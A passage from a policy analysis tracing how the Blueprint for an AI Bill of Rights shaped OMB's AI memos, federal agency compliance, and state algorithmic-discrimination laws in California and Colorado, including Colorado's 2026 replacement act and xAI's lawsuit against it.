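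Some of the people were the same too. Lynne Parker, who spoke for OSTP when the 2025 memo came out, had worked there in the first Trump administration and again under Biden. During the Biden years she co-wrote a post on the office's AI work that covered the planned bill of rights. Michael Kratsios, now OSTP's director, had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term. Friedler and Selbst add that OMB's staff had already been through a public comment process and would not have wanted to repeat it.

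Friedler and Selbst emphasize administrative need most. Agencies reported more than 2,000 uses of AI in 2024, from chatbots to detecting invasive bullfrogs. OMB's one technical office could not write rules for each use, and broad principles would have left every agency to work out its own procedures. Any administration would therefore want guidance more specific than principles but less specific than rules for each use, and a usable version already existed.

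These explanations are all plausible and compatible. The statutes best explain the existence of a memo, the inventories and the remaining references to discrimination. They do less to explain why OMB kept human appeals or the duty to switch off systems that do not comply. Friedler and Selbst's own comparison with Canada suggests that administrative need does not fully explain those choices either. Canadian departments fill in a questionnaire that produces a risk score, which determines which procedures apply and who must approve the system. OMB could have adopted a similar approach, but it mostly kept the 2024 design, which came largely from the Blueprint.

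### Purchasing and the NIST framework

Like its predecessor, the 2025 purchasing memo ties contracts to the rules on use, so a vendor that sells high-impact AI to an agency must enable the agency to meet the minimum practices. In July, the administration added a political test for AI purchases.

The White House released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, along with three executive orders. The same day, Ghavi and Katsuki (2025) noted in *White House Releases AI Action Plan* that the plan's strategic focus was keeping an edge over China. In *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment*, Lee, Huffman and colleagues (2025) saw the package as a push to buy and use AI rapidly across the government.

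One of the three, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it treats DEI as the main ideology to exclude. Lander and Nelson had wanted to use the government's purchasing power to protect people's rights, and Trump used it for nearly the opposite purpose. The order concerns what language models write, so it does not stop an agency from testing a benefits model for racial disparities. Vendors may still hesitate to advertise work on bias to a government that considers DEI a defect.

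The Action Plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its framework. This would matter less than the changes to the memo, because the framework is voluntary and companies could still test for bias. The framework also lists managing "harmful bias" as one of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, and the instruction to NIST does not mention that characteristic.

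### What agencies did

Agencies' first reports under the 2024 memo came due after Trump had won the election, and their quality varied widely. Friedler and Selbst compare two departments that reported similar numbers of AI uses. Veterans Affairs reported 229, of which 145 affected rights or safety, and almost all of those 145 had extensions. The Justice Department reported 240, of which 140 affected rights or safety, and took no extensions.

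Justice did better on formal compliance, but it listed the key risks as "None" for every system in use that it had to assess. These included biometric systems and ShotSpotter, a gunfire detector that a study funded by the department had examined critically. Veterans Affairs was late with most of its systems but thorough with the rest. For a model that predicts veterans' suicide risk, it warned that clinicians might rely too much on the score and that bias could skew who got care, and it admitted that the model's performance was getting worse. The number of systems that formally comply is therefore a poor guide to how well an agency manages risk.

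The 2025 memo's deadline passed on 3 April 2026. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department also said it complied, although it listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details from documents. NASA said its single high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was not complete. The State Department had two high-impact uses left and gave no information about appeals for either.

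Other agencies reclassified some of their systems. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot assistants out of the high-impact category, which exempted them from the minimum practices, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records system. An office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, so these changes were not necessarily evasion. Three agencies, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had found no high-impact uses. Formal waivers were very rare.

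The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor published an updated inventory. Homeland Security had been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that this was no excuse for missing a deadline known a year ahead. Homeland Security's systems include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. The memo presumes that this use is high-impact, so the department had to document the safeguards or switch the app off. It had not publicly shown that it had done either.

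## State discrimination laws and discussions abroad

States can directly regulate the private landlords, employers and lenders who make many of the decisions the Blueprint covers, whereas OMB's memos never applied to them. From 2023, some state lawmakers tried to do so, using the Blueprint as a source. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination is the easiest part to trace, because legislators often copy definitions from earlier texts and small changes in the wording can show which text they used.

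### One definition in four texts

The White House OSTP published its definition of algorithmic discrimination in October 2022. Four months later, Biden used it in the White House's *Executive Order 14091* (2023), on racial equity. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly, put a version in her bill AB 331, the California Legislature's *Automated decision tools* (2023). In May 2024, the Colorado General Assembly passed *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which has a similar definition.

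| Text | Central wording | Protected traits |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | Systems "contribute to unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" | Race, sex, age, disability and others |
| Executive Order 14091 | The same | Adds limited English proficiency, and traits that are "actual or perceived" |
| AB 331 | A tool "contributes to unjustified differential treatment or impacts disfavoring people" | Keeps both additions; adds reproductive health |
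| SB 24-205 | Use of a system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" | Keeps all three additions, in alphabetical order |

The order's version copies the Blueprint's with light edits. Besides making the additions, Biden's staff shortened "related medical conditions" to "related conditions" in the passage on pregnancy. The privacy group EPIC also named the Blueprint as the source in *President Biden Signs Executive Order Advancing Racial Equity*.

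AB 331 includes all three of the order's changes, so Bauer-Kahan probably worked from the order rather than directly from the Blueprint. She introduced the bill 17 days before Biden signed the order, but the wording in the table dates from April 2023, after four rounds of amendments.

Colorado's definition resembles the others, but its drafters rewrote most of the sentence. Like California's AB 331, it includes the word "differential" and reproductive health. Neither is in the Blueprint's definition, which suggests that the drafters used AB 331 or a related bill.

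Colorado also replaced the Blueprint's "unjustified" with "unlawful", which was its most important change. If a landlord's screening software rejects more Black applicants for no good reason, but in a way that housing law allows, the Blueprint's definition covers this and Colorado's does not. As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *SB24-205* (2024) would at least have covered a system that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment, but the final act required an unlawful result.

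### Measures that cite the Blueprint

*Impacts of the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2023) lists nine examples from the Blueprint's first year. Data & Society, the research institute that published it, had publicly celebrated the Blueprint and counted generously. It wrote that Executive Order 14091 "requires" agencies to protect the public from algorithmic discrimination, but Biden told them to "consider opportunities" to do so. Two other entries, a joint statement by four federal agencies and guidance on hiring software, explain how regulators would apply existing civil rights law. The list gives no evidence that either came from the Blueprint.

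Three state measures on the list have a firmer connection, because by Data & Society's account each one refers to the Blueprint:

- Connecticut's SB 1103, which became law in June 2023, set up a working group to assess the Blueprint, recommend AI regulation and adopt a similar bill of rights for the state.
- California's Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, which the legislature adopted in August 2023, affirmed its commitment to the Blueprint's principles. A resolution of this kind states a position and creates no duties.
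- California's Executive Order N-12-23, which the governor issued in September 2023, told state agencies to write guidelines for the public sector's use of generative AI, building on the Blueprint.

Connecticut passed a broader AI act in 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the act makes clear that using an automated system is no defence to a discrimination claim, and that it will require employers to disclose more about automated hiring tools from October 2027. The act also covers chatbots and frontier models, which have little to do with the Blueprint's concerns. It is unclear how much the working group's reading of the Blueprint contributed to the act.

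AB 331 is the clearest case of a state bill built on the Blueprint. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s AB 331 Regulating Automated Decision Tools Passes Committee* (2023) announced that it "builds on" Biden's AI bill of rights. The committee's own analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 331 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2023), went through the bill principle by principle:

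- For safe and effective systems, developers and users of a tool had to assess its impact every year and send the assessment to the state's Civil Rights Department.
- For discrimination, they had to run a programme to manage the risk, and the bill banned the use of tools in ways that discriminate.
- For notice, they had to tell people about the tool no later than the moment of use.
- For human alternatives, people could ask for another process if the tool alone made the decision and an alternative was technically feasible.

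The bill left out data privacy because California already had extensive legislation on it. It went further than the Blueprint in one way, because from 2026 it would have let people who suffered actual harm from algorithmic discrimination sue the organisation that used the tool. That right is closer to the "meaningful recourse" in Lander and Nelson's article than anything OSTP published.

Nineteen business associations, led by the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed AB 331. They argued that yearly assessments would burden small firms, that it was unclear what counted as a single violation, and that two state agencies were already writing rules on the same subject. They also asked how an emergency room could give notice before using a tool. The committee thought the emergency room objection deserved an amendment and pointed out that the bill already exempted most employers with fewer than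 25 staff from the assessments.

AB 331 stalled in 2023 and formally failed on 1 February 2024. Two weeks later Bauer-Kahan introduced a successor in the California Legislature, AB 2930 (*Automated decision systems*, 2024). It reached the state Senate, which moved it to the inactive file on 31 August.

### Colorado's act of 2024

Colorado passed an AI discrimination law in 2024, which California had failed to do. The act required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. AI counted as high-risk if it was a substantial factor in decisions about education, jobs, loans, essential government services, healthcare, housing, insurance or legal services.

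A business that used such a system also had to run a risk management programme, complete an impact assessment every year and after any major change, and check every year that the system was not discriminating. If it met these and the act's other requirements, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise. The act measured risk programmes against the voluntary NIST framework or an equivalent standard, which would have made the framework part of a legal test.

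The Blueprint probably contributed little to the act beyond the definition, which came from it indirectly. The law firm Goodwin, in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), describes the act as modelled on the EU's approach of grading AI systems by risk.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205 with reservations. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* quotes his request that lawmakers "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on a rewrite in either the regular or the special session in 2025, and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. The act never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces it from 1 January 2027.

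### What the replacement keeps

The new act covers automated technology that "materially influences" a similar range of decisions.

| Blueprint principle | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and effective systems | Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Neither; developers must disclose known limitations to businesses that use the system |
| Algorithmic discrimination protections | Duty of care; reports to the attorney general | Neither; existing discrimination law still applies |
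| Data privacy | Chance to correct wrong data | Chance to correct wrong data |
| Notice and explanation | Notice before the decision; reasons if it is adverse | Notice before use; explanation within 30 days if the outcome is adverse |
| Human alternatives | Chance to appeal | Human review "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

The new act is more specific than the Blueprint about human review. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to the software.

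Colorado and the Trump administration have cut nearly opposite parts of the Blueprint. OMB's 2025 memo kept testing and impact assessments but dropped most direct notice. In Colorado, people will know about the system, but the act will not require anyone to examine it for bias. A tenant whom the software rejects can find out that it influenced the decision and correct a mistaken eviction record. But the landlord no longer has to check whether the software rejects more Black applicants than white ones, and the tenant can't tell that from her own case.

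The repeal removes the duty to look for discrimination, but it does not make any kind of discrimination legal, because the 2024 definition covered only discrimination that was already unlawful.

Supporters of the change said the old act was driving business away. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026) quotes Lisa Frizell, the state Senate minority leader, who said it had a "chilling effect" on attracting technology companies and "actually ran some off", though the article does not name any of those companies. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 act. The replacement passed both houses by overwhelming majorities.

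In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC criticised the loss of the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, and said that the law exempts many of the industries likely to use these systems. It also objected that only the attorney general can enforce the law, although the 2024 act did not let people sue under it either. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* (2026). Until 2030, businesses will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can act.

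The law firm Goodwin thinks the replacement is more than a rollback. The legislature removed exemptions for banks and some other regulated businesses, and the law now covers a system if it is more than a trivial factor in a decision, which is probably a lower threshold than "substantial factor". Davis Wright Tremaine calls the new scope "significantly narrower". The two firms are partly describing different things, since the duties are clearly lighter but more businesses may have some duty.

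Goodwin also expects companies to keep testing for bias voluntarily. If someone sues under Colorado's discrimination laws, the new act divides liability between developer and user according to fault, and neither can shift its share to the other by contract. Evidence of careful testing would therefore be useful in court. The prediction is plausible for a large employer with lawyers and a history of lawsuits, but less so for a small landlord, because the incentive depends on applicants suing and few of them will see a pattern of bias.

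### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the 2024 act. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) quotes xAI's free speech argument that the act made developers "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". xAI also argued that the act was too vague, burdened trade between states and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

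The speech argument fits xAI's chatbot, Grok, better than it fits a model that scores loan applications. Colorado had mostly exempted chatbots that only provide information, as long as their usage policies banned discriminatory or harmful content, and xAI could object to that condition.

The US Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) summarises the department's claim that the act both compelled and authorised discrimination by race, sex and religion. "Authorised" probably refers to an exception in the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination that let businesses use AI to widen their pool of applicants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The claim that the act compelled discrimination fits the administration's wider rejection of disparate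 impact.

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the deadlines, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on 27 April, as Bloomberg Law's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Weiser cannot investigate or penalise violations of the act that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (a temporary block while the case continues) or within 14 days after the ruling.

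The order also covers any replacement passed in the same session, so if the court has not ruled by 1 January 2027, the new act will take effect without being enforced. EPIC noted that some or all of xAI's claims may now be moot because the legislature has removed many of the provisions xAI challenged, but xAI had signalled that it would file a new motion.

Mills reported on 8 October that enforcement was still suspended and that Weiser's office would hold a hearing on its proposed rules on 26 October. The article is not fully reliable, since it wrongly states that the new act requires impact assessments. In November, Colorado voters elected Secretary of State Jena Griswold as the next attorney general, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*. She will inherit the case if it is still open.

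### Federal pressure on state laws

The Justice Department's move was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under an order Trump signed in December 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. A later White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, describes its purpose as protecting innovation from the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that varying state laws create.

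A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, generally requires an act of Congress, so in March 2026 the administration published a framework for such an act. EPIC's *White House AI Framework Protects AI Companies, Not People* (2026) reports that the framework asks Congress to override state laws that could obstruct American "global AI dominance". The framework would spare general consumer protection laws and laws that protect children. EPIC objected that it would not spare state privacy laws or AI-specific laws, and offers no general privacy protections in return.

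Congress has not enacted such a law. Republicans had already failed to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which Polis supported and 40 attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed. In October 2026, Mills wrote that there was no federal AI law.

Meanwhile, the administration continued to oppose state AI laws. In July, Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which Colorado had repealed two months earlier.

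Federal pressure probably affected the timing of Colorado's retreat more than its direction. Polis had asked for changes in 2024, when Biden was still president, and businesses had lobbied for them ever since, but the legislature had twice failed to agree on a rewrite. In 2026, with a lawsuit pending and the Justice Department on xAI's side, the bill appeared late in the session and "just flew through", Frizell said. The federal campaign has had less effect elsewhere, and Goodwin finds that it has not slowed state lawmaking on AI.

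### Other countries

There is little evidence that the Blueprint influenced policy outside the United States. Data & Society's list of the Blueprint's impacts, which ends in September 2023, includes no foreign examples, though the organization had good reason to include them. NIST, an American agency, compared the Blueprint with the OECD's AI recommendation and the EU's proposed AI Act in a draft table, but this does not show that anyone abroad had used the Blueprint.

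Similar ideas in foreign laws would be weak evidence of the Blueprint's influence, because the main international texts are older. The OECD adopted its recommendation in 2019, and the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, six months before Lander and Nelson published their article. In its table, NIST matched the Blueprint's protections against algorithmic discrimination with "fairness" in the OECD text and "non-discrimination" in the EU's. The right to reach a person also had a precedent in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

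A reference to the Blueprint by name would be stronger evidence of its influence than similar ideas alone, but it would not be conclusive. Diplomats drafting a joint statement with the United States have reasons to mention an American document even if it has not changed their own policy.

European influence on American law is easier to find than the reverse. If Goodwin is right about the model for Colorado's 2024 act, the most ambitious American law on algorithmic discrimination took its structure from the EU's AI Act. In May 2026, the same month Colorado replaced its act, EU institutions agreed to delay parts of theirs.
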